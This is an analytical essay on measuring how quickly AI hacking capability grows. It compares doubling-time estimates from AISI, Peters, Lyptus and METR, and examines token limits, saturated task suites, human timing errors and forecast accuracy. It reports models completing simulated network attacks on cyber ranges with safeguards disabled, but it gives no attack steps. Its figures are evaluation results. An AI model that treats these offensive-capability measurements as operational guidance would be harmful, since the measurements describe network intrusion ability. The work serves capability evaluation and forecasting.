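The choice of start date can explain the whole gap between AISI's doubling-time estimates of eight months and 4.7 months. Early 2023 to mid-2025 is about 28 months, or 3.5 doublings at eight months each. If capability was already doubling every 4.7 months during the last eight months, it doubled 1.7 times in that period. That leaves 1.8 doublings for the first 20 months, or about one every 11 months. AISI's estimates could therefore both be right if growth was slower at first and then sped up.

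In that case the acceleration happened about a year before AISI's November estimate, which averaged growth from before and after it. The average still underestimated the growth that followed. Extrapolating it eight months from mid-2025 would have predicted that the horizon would double, but with a doubling time of 4.7 months it more than triples.

AISI also had newer models in February, which may have contributed to the change. It could separate their effect from that of the later start date by fitting the November data from late 2024 onwards or the February data from early 2023 onwards, but its account of the revision includes neither calculation. The change from 8 to 4.7 months is only partly a revision in the strict sense, because the two estimates cover different periods.

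AISI checked the second estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth per year. This range shows that no single model produced the result, but it isn't a confidence interval and doesn't include uncertainty about the tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI warns that a larger sample of long tasks could move the horizons either way.

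In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps the institute had seen since it began testing. Both models had beaten the 4.7-month trend, but the paper gave no new doubling time. AISI's December announcement about the Zero Energy range described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The 4.7-month estimate from February appears to be the latest doubling time AISI has published.

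### Why Lyptus found slower growth than Peters

Peters tested models on 552 tasks. Nearly two-thirds were short command-line exercises, most of which take an expert seconds. The rest came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Only the 40 tasks in the hardest collection had recorded human times, because the organisers had logged when the first team succeeded. Peters estimated the other times, mostly with help from an AI model. He gave each model one attempt per task to keep the cost down.

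The five-month trend rests on seven models. Three came out between November 2019 and March 2022, and four between June 2024 and June 2025. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and other models from the gap, but their makers had withdrawn them. A straight line fitted to two clusters of points can't show whether the pace changed between them.

Peters published no interval for the doubling time, but one can work out a rough one from the $R^2$ of 0.94, the share of the variation in log horizons that the line accounts for. With $n$ models, the slope divided by its standard error is

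$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2(n-2)}{1-R^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 5}{0.06}} \approx 8.9$$

so the standard error is about 11% of the slope. With seven points, a 95% interval reaches 2.57 standard errors to either side, which gives a doubling time between 3.9 and 7.0 months. This is too narrow, because it ignores any error that the seven horizons share. But Lyptus's 9.8 months is well outside it, so the ordinary scatter of models around the line probably doesn't explain the difference. Something about the measurement must have changed.

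In a later note, Peters announced that he and Jack Payne would extend the study, with Payne leading. They planned to pay a security professional for time estimates, run each model three to five times per task, and include models that had been too expensive before. They also planned to add two collections of tasks built on real software vulnerabilities, because all the long tasks in the first study were competition puzzles. The resulting Lyptus study involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks, about half as many tasks as Peters had used, so a bigger sample isn't the reason for the slower figure.

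The longer period isn't the reason either. Lyptus added models up to early 2026. Growth has been faster since 2024, so those models should have shortened the doubling time.

More accurate human timings could have made growth look either faster or slower. Peters suspected that his competition times were too short, because elite teams had set them and ordinary professionals would take longer. Correcting for this would raise the time estimates for the hard tasks. Recent models can solve some of those tasks, so their horizons would rise and growth would look faster. The correction Peters expected therefore can't explain the slowdown.

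GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model with which both series begin, came out 67 months before the newest model in Peters's study. At five months per doubling, that is 13.4 doublings, or roughly 11,000-fold growth. If the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, GPT-2's would have been about 0.03 seconds, or 0.16 seconds with a six-month doubling time. Both estimates are shorter than the shortest task in the study, which took half a second.

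Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, about a thousand times higher than Peters's estimate. That change alone would have lengthened Peters's doubling time to 19 months. Lyptus also gave recent models longer horizons, though the increase was by a smaller factor, and the resulting doubling time was 9.8 months. The two studies differ mainly in their estimates of AI's hacking ability in 2019, and that difference is of little use in planning for next year.

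The estimated level of capability, by contrast, was revised upward. At Peters's pace, the six-minute horizon of June 2025 would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. But the best two models of that month, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours in the Lyptus study, about ten times as long, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. Some of the gap is due to progress and some to a change in how the horizon was measured. Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, while Peters had cut models off after 15 or 25 uses of a tool.

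Peters forecast that models would reach week-long tasks in the second half of 2030. Going from 3.2 hours in February 2026 to a 168-hour week takes 5.7 doublings. At 9.8 months per doubling, models would get there in October 2030, about when Peters forecast. At 5.7 months per doubling, the rate Lyptus found for the period since 2024, they would get there in late 2028. So although the doubling time nearly doubled, the forecast date either stayed about the same or moved about two years earlier.

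### Later start dates give shorter doubling times

The headline doubling times of 5.7 months from Lyptus and 5 months from Peters cover different periods, so the first does not confirm the second. The Lyptus figure comparable with Peters's is 9.8 months.

The estimates show a clearer pattern when sorted by the start of the period they cover than by publication date. Doubling times get shorter as the start date gets later: 9.8 months since 2019, 8 since early 2023, 5.7 since 2024 and 4.7 since late 2024. Peters's estimate of 5 months since 2019 is the exception, probably because of the doubtful figure for GPT-2.

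Lyptus's two figures are useful because they come from one study, with the same tasks and timings. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 shortened the doubling time by a factor of 1.72. AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 months shortened it by a factor of 1.70. The match is partly coincidence, since AISI's first period began in 2023, but it shows that changing the start date can produce a revision of this size without any new evidence. METR's software data show a smaller difference, with a doubling time 1.45 times shorter for 2024 models than for the whole period.

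These results are not independent, because the groups tested many of the same models. If a few companies made unusually fast progress in 2025, it would show up in every group's data. Picking a start date after looking at the chart can also exaggerate the change. AISI did have a reason for its start date that didn't depend on the hacking results, though, since reasoning models were a new kind of system.

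Even the trend lines fitted to short periods may be too flat at the end. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were above both of Lyptus's trend lines, even though Lyptus had included them in the study. If the growth rate is rising, a straight line fitted to the logarithms tends to run above the points in the middle and below those at both ends. Two models released in the same month are weak evidence that the rate is rising. But if it is, the next models will also land above the line, and refitting it will shorten the estimated doubling time again.

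### An index without human task times

All the doubling times above depend on someone's judgement of how long tasks take people. The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined AI models' scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. A point on this index doesn't correspond to any amount of human work, so the index has no doubling time.

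Epoch AI instead measured how far ahead of schedule a model was. It fitted a straight line to the index scores since early 2025 and calculated how much later the line would have reached the new model's score. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A model 7 months ahead of AISI's 4.7-month doubling trend would have a time horizon 2.8 times as long as the trend implied, and a lead of 3 or 13 months would make it 1.6 or 6.8 times as long.

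The Mythos Preview result is for the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. An earlier version had scored close to GPT-5.5, and some of the public argument about whether the model was a leap in capability came from people comparing different versions.

The index adds less to AISI's evidence than its total of fifteen benchmarks suggests, because it includes AISI's own hacking challenges and cyber ranges, as well as two benchmarks that Lyptus ran. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: AISI's ranges, a benchmark that Anthropic built and ran itself, ExploitBench, and ExploitGym. The last two are the most useful here because they were still hard enough to separate the best models.

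The index also mostly measures how well models can exploit a known weakness. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

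Measuring how many months newer models are ahead of the old trend can help distinguish an isolated jump from faster growth. The lead stays roughly the same after an isolated jump but keeps growing if the trend itself has sped up. For instance, if the doubling time had dropped from 4.7 months to 3, the best models would gain almost seven months on the old trend every year.

The early evidence fits a jump followed by ordinary growth. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview, was only modestly better. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model. The jump was not confined to one company, since by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The article doesn't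 give the number of months by which GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of that trend, so we can't tell whether the lead had grown.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra later solved in all 11 of its completed runs. When one model always fails a range and another always solves it, we can tell that the second is better, but not how many months of progress separate them.

### What the sign test can show

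AISI's only revision was upward. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, a single revision would be upward half the time. Including the change from Peters's doubling time of 5 months to Lyptus's 9.8 months, which implies slower growth, gives one upward revision and one downward.

A forecaster who revises upward 80% of the time would produce that sequence with a probability of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for one who revises in either direction equally often. This favours the unbiased forecaster by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence. The result also depends on the choice of measure, because the second revision becomes upward too if we score the date of week-long tasks instead of the doubling time and use Lyptus's figure for the period since 2024. Even then, an unbiased forecaster would revise upward both times with a probability of 0.25. AISI would have to publish four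 more revisions before the test could detect a bias.

Among published doubling times for hacking tasks, AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 is the only case of a group shortening its own estimate. Not every new estimate has been shorter than the last, and the published figures don't support the popular impression of a long series of shorter estimates.

The impression that forecasts are systematically revised upward comes mainly from new models that beat the trend lines. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex did so in February 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol by July. Counting each group of releases as one event gives three misses, all upward, which has a one-in-eight chance if misses are equally likely in either direction. Even this count overstates the evidence, because once the best models have jumped above a line, later models will stay above it as long as growth continues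 at the old pace, and that isn't a new surprise. To show that GPT-5.6 Sol was a new surprise, an analyst would have to refit the line with Mythos Preview included and check whether GPT-5.6 Sol beat the new line.

Evidence already available in November 2025 makes a better case for predictability. METR's faster recent trend was a reason to expect that any hacking estimate giving more weight to recent data would show a shorter doubling time. AISI also called its eight-month figure "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time was probably shorter. That qualification appears beside the chart, but the executive summary, which more officials will have read, gives the figure without it.

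## How the choice of measure changes the growth rate

AISI could have got a different doubling time from the same models by allowing them more text, setting longer tasks or timing more human experts. It has published only two estimates, which is too few to work out how much such choices matter. METR's software series is more informative because METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and retested many older models on the new ones, so we can separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of better models.

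### Token budgets

AISI limits each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens. It found that without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit also keeps results comparable over time. But both the limit and AISI's simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempt) make the models look less capable than they are.

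The understatement can be large. Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with ten million tokens instead of two million, and the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus found for models since 2024. Some of the gain may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens, because a model that solves a task half the time will succeed on about half of its retries.

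The limit distorts the doubling time if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and AISI reports that they do. As a rough approximation, suppose a model's horizon $h$ grows with its token budget $B$ like this:

$$h(B) = h(B_0)\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)^{g}$$

The exponent $g$ measures how much the model gains from a bigger budget, and GPT-5.3 Codex's two results imply a $g$ of about 0.76. If an older model has exponent $g_1$ and a newer one $g_2$, the number of doublings between them is

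$$n(B) = n(B_0) + (g_2 - g_1)\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons of one hour and three hours at a budget of two million tokens. The horizon then doubles 1.58 times in a year, or once every 7.6 months. If $g$ is 0.25 for the older model and 0.75 for the newer one, raising the budget to ten million tokens for both adds 1.16 doublings to the gap between them, and the doubling time falls to 4.4 months.

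A tight token limit could also make growth look too fast. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, the limit holds older models back most, and part of the measured growth comes from more efficient token use. AISI's evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens comes from its cyber ranges, where it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. It can't run the same check on its task suite, because the horizons there can't be measured without the limit.

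METR's staff instead check after a set of runs whether the model had enough tokens, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI used METR's data to estimate an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, only slightly shorter than its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit, but it gives no sign that the effect is large.

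### When models solve the longest tasks

Six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

This is a ceiling effect. AISI estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which the model starts to fail, so if a model passed every task in the suite, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. AISI therefore reports very wide upper error bars for both models.

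The lower limit is also weaker than it looks. If a model can solve a fraction $q$ of all hacking tasks of this length, its chance of solving six randomly chosen tasks is $q^6$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 61%. The six tasks alone therefore can't rule out an 80% horizon below eight hours for Mythos Preview, and they put no upper limit on it.

METR reached a similar point in May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows METR's rule for fitting trends and leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule excludes unreliable measurements, but it can flatten the trend. If two models come out in the same month with horizons of 12 and 20 hours, only the 12-hour model is included.

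With few failures left in the data, the horizon also depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, and the 50% horizons fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or more than a month of growth if horizons double every four months.

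The 80% horizons that AISI prefers can behave even more strangely. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 50% horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ fix the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.86, which gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and solves some long ones that the first model never could. The fitted curve must fall more gently, so the 50% horizon might rise to 80 minutes while $\beta$ drops to 0.6. The 80% horizon would then fall to 8 minutes even though the successor is the better model, a possibility that METR acknowledges.

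Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Moss also fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

When models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, the obvious remedy is a harder test, but that starts a new series. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that could still separate the best models in the spring. It scored 39% on a version OpenAI also used, which was rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That drop is unlikely to be mistaken for a decline in the model, but when a new suite gives higher scores, people may mistake the increase for progress because they expect progress.

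### How long tasks take people

Most human times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions. AISI's six longest tasks have a similar problem. These tasks determine the time horizons of the newest models, so those horizons are based on the weakest human data.

Even timed attempts can mislead, because METR averages only the successful ones and so ignores people who worked for hours and gave up. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. METR, however, suspects that its horizons are too long, because its contractors know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

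Neither problem has much effect on the doubling time. Even if failed attempts had raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, that would add only 0.2 doublings to a series with more than ten. This is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look too slow. Suppose that, relative to an average professional, the people who attempted ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted one-minute tasks. The two kinds of task would then differ in length by a factor of 1,200 instead of 600. Correcting for this would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 6.3 months, which is noticeable but small compared with most of the revisions people argue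 about.

Hacking contests have a worse version of this problem. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters's first study, took its contest times from the fastest teams, and the fastest time gets shorter as more teams enter. If equally skilled teams vary as much as the people METR timed, by a factor of about 2.3, the fastest of ten will typically take a little over a quarter of the usual time, and the fastest of a hundred about an eighth. Two equally hard puzzles could differ more than twofold in recorded length just because one contest was bigger. This would distort the doubling time only if the long puzzles came from bigger or smaller contests than the short ones.

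Even with perfect timings, the question of scale would remain. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so nobody can say whether a step from one model to the next was large or small in any absolute sense. In METR's data, for example, difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who found this, also showed that their more flexible curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original error bars.

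This criticism does little to weaken the evidence for the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use human time as its unit. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Steady exponential growth in METR's horizons therefore corresponds to a steady linear rise in estimated ability.

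### What changed in METR's software series

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
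|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (oldest three models from TH1) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The tasks are the same throughout the TH1 column, so the whole fall in doubling time from 196 days to 109 comes from leaving out older models. For the same period, the new suite shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in both recent periods and made no difference in the full one, where METR had to reuse the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This comparison is imperfect because METR did not retest every model in the TH1 series.

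METR's estimate of the pace appears to have more than doubled between the original seven months and the new 89 days, mostly because of the choice of period. On a logarithmic scale, the start date accounts for about three-quarters of the change and the suite for the rest if we change the start date first. If we change the suite first, the start date accounts for all of it.

Adding models up to November 2025 lowered METR's full-period estimate by only about 5%, from 207 days in the METR team's paper to 196. A few new points at the end of six years of data barely move the fitted line, even if they are well above it.

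The new suite made the recent trend steeper because it lowered the early horizons and raised the later ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The GPT-4 horizons were between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is least informative about its difficulty. Part of the steepening may therefore come from a very small change in GPT-4's performance.

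METR changed its testing software at the same time, which also affected some results. On the same TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These estimates have wide error bars, and METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small share of the total change.

METR warns against treating the difference between the 165-day and 131-day estimates as just noise, even though the 131-day estimate lies inside the error range of the 165-day one. That range shows how much the result would vary with a completely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks were the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both datasets, so it doesn't treat the datasets as independent replications. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, TH1.1 measures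 something slightly different, and the change from 165 days to 131 is not strictly a revision.

Readers treated the faster growth rate as an upward revision. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post whose headline announced growth of "10x/Year", said that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster" and contrasted them with the old rate of 3.3-fold a year. The post also mentioned that METR had already seen signs of faster growth in 2024. But METR had not changed its estimate for the period behind the 3.3-fold figure.

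In November 2026, METR updated the trend with results from a further suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time across TH1.1 and TH2 was about 3.6 months, and the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

This doubling time of about 110 days is roughly half the original seven months. It is also shorter than January's 131 days for models since 2023, but longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024. METR's estimate of the growth rate has therefore risen a lot, risen a little, or fallen, depending on which earlier figure is used for comparison. To measure the effect of new models alone, an analyst would have to keep the start date fixed and use only tasks that both suites share. The human completion times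 in the new suite are mostly estimates, so any consistent error in them would affect the newest models most.

### Tasks where growth looks slower

All of these suites consist mainly of tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent growth on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools. AI companies have trained their models hardest on problems with answers that are easy to check, which may explain the difference. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

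Hacking belongs with programming here because success is easy to check, since a model either retrieves the hidden text or it doesn't. Hacking suites should therefore show the faster growth, but that growth may not extend to the parts of a real attack that are harder to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI to estimate the time horizon for real work. At 80% success, the horizon was 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the METR-based estimates between June and October 2026.

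However, Naam's METR-based figures are extrapolated from a general capability index, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error. Four months is also a short time to measure growth. Still, METR saw a similar weakness when it added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and according to Faisal none was good enough.

### Results from cyber ranges

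When AISI published its 4.7-month estimate, it had only two cyber ranges, too few to calculate a time horizon, but it counted how many steps each model completed. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network, has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

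A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI took the later version's results as a sign that a model can improve noticeably without a new release. The difference between the two Mythos Preview versions, three finishes against six, is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would produce a gap that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. The later version also solved the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which adds some support because no model had solved it before.

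Counting steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, but it doesn't give a growth rate. We don't know that the seventeenth step is as hard as the third, so we can't say that completing 22 steps shows 38% more capability than completing 16. The count also can't go above 32, and it depends on the token budget.

AISI built Zero Energy as a harder range, in consultation with the NCSC. It has stronger security controls, and AISI says the designers did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the range, but neither of the Astra models failed a completed run. GPT-6 Astra has one fewer run than GPT-6.2 Astra because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

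The models had advantages that an attacker would usually lack. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra unintended internal access, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. If all three models had the same access, the error doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed, but it did make the range easier than AISI intended. Thesis9 also reports that the fastest run used an estimated $50 of computing.

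The jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 could be used to estimate the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, though the estimate may be unreliable. If the runs were independent, 12 successes would put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence. One could then put that rate and a low one for GPT-5.6 Sol into the time-horizon curve and calculate how far apart the models must be.

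That calculation would be wrong, because the curve describes how success declines across many tasks. On a single task, a model tends to succeed every time or fail every time. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third and always failed another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result throughout, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent.

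Twelve runs on one range are therefore closer to one observation than to twelve. A rise in the score from zero to 100% could mean that GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that it is slightly better at one thing Zero Energy requires. The date on which a model first solves the range isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, which also requires a measured difference between two capability levels.

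A collection of tests with intermediate scores gives a better idea of the gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, the company's set of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

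These gains are large but far smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding, and their size depends on the test. The odds of success rose about tenfold on the easy challenges but only two- to threefold on the medium and hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's labels can't be used as a scale of difficulty for AI. Comparing the same two models gives a dramatic number on Zero Energy and a modest one on the medium challenges.

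### A revision without any progress

A change of suite can produce an upward revision by itself. In an invented example, a laboratory tests five models, released six months apart, and finds that their horizons double every six months. Its tasks are becoming too easy, so it builds a new suite with longer ones. It can't afford to time people on these tasks, so it uses experts' estimates, which are twice as long as real timings would have been. Every model would therefore have twice the horizon on the new suite.

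| Model | Release month | Old suite | New suite | Published series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| B | 6 | 20 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| C | 12 | 40 min | 80 min | 40 min |
| D | 18 | 80 min | 160 min | 160 min |
| E | 24 | 160 min | 320 min | 320 min |
| **Doubling time** | | **6 months** | **6 months** | **4.6 months** |

The developers have withdrawn models A, B and C, so the laboratory can retest only D and E. It publishes the old suite's results for A, B and C and the new suite's results for D and E. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the combined results gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. Growth appears faster, although the laboratory has tested no new model and either suite alone would have given a doubling time of six months.

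If the early models are dropped as no longer relevant and the trend starts at model C, the doubling time falls to four months. Forecasts change even more. The forecast for the best horizon a year after model E is 10.7 hours with the old suite and 32 hours with the joined series, which has a doubling time of 4.6 months. Of this threefold difference, a factor of two comes from the experts' long estimates and a factor of 1.5 from the steeper line.

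An analyst can correct for this by allowing a shift at the change of suite:

$$\log_2 h = a + bt + cs$$

Here $t$ is the release date in months, and $s$ is 0 for results from the old suite and 1 for results from the new one. The fit gives $c = 1$, so the new suite doubles the measured horizons, and $b = 1/6$ of a doubling per month, which is the correct pace. But if model D had been a real leap and the new suite had been accurate, the published series would have looked the same, and the correction would have removed the leap. Telling these two cases apart requires a model with results on both suites. If the laboratory had kept access to C, or published D's old result next to its new one, readers could have seen the factor of two directly.

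In practice, a new task suite changes different models' time horizons by different factors. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the changes in the retested horizons ranged from a 57% fall to a 55% rise. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so adjusting them all by the same factor would not have removed the effect on the slope. AISI is now developing harder cyber tests, and its next doubling time will be comparable with the 4.7-month estimate only if it also publishes results for some of the same models on both the old and new tasks.

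## Cyber benchmark forecasts compared with results

Forecasting the best score on a fixed set of tasks by a fixed date avoids most of the problems with changing suites and start dates. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people made such forecasts in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The median forecast was that the best AI system would score 62% by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. The organisers settled the question at 82%.

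### Who answered and how the organisers settled the question

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had five questions on benchmarks, four on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern. All the questions were optional, and 345 people answered the one on Cybench. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces the questions and the background information given to respondents.

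AI Digest's respondents underestimated Cybench results, even though they probably expected faster AI progress than almost any other group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, according to Epoch AI. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

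The question was about the best score of any AI system on Cybench's original 40 tasks. A system could make up to ten attempts at a task, as long as no more was spent on computing than a human would be paid for the same work. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same question, gives the full rules.

The 82% comes from Anthropic, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks and reported the average success rate for a single attempt. The missing task could have changed the score by only about two points. The number of attempts matters more. Opus 4.5 would probably have scored higher with the ten attempts the rules allowed, so the forecast may have been low by more than 20 points.

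Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 60% on the same tasks in single attempts. By that measure, the median forecast looked almost exactly right until Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, a few weeks before the deadline. But with more attempts, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have solved about 30 tasks, according to a trader on the Manifold market. If so, the forecast would have been too low even without Opus 4.5.

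### Was Cybench an exception?

The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain that the median respondent expected.

| Benchmark | Subject | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
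| OSWorld | using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

Four of the five results were above the forecast, but two of those four were so close that they hardly count as misses. If each result were equally likely to be above or below its forecast, at least four out of five would be above it 19% of the time. Cybench, the hacking benchmark, had the largest upward miss, but there would be a one in five chance of that even if hacking were no different from the other subjects.

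Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 ranges contained it, compared with 86% to 87% for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld. These respondents were overconfident about Cybench, but most of them had considered a score of 82% plausible.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant. If people generally underestimated AI progress, the most bullish respondents should have scored best. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third, reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

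The staff of the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, did particularly well on Cybench. But they expected too much progress on other benchmarks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One of them did worst on SWE-Bench Verified, and two did worst on RE-Bench. Forecasters who expect fast progress everywhere will do well on whichever benchmarks improve fastest, so the staff's success on Cybench does not show that they understood hacking better.

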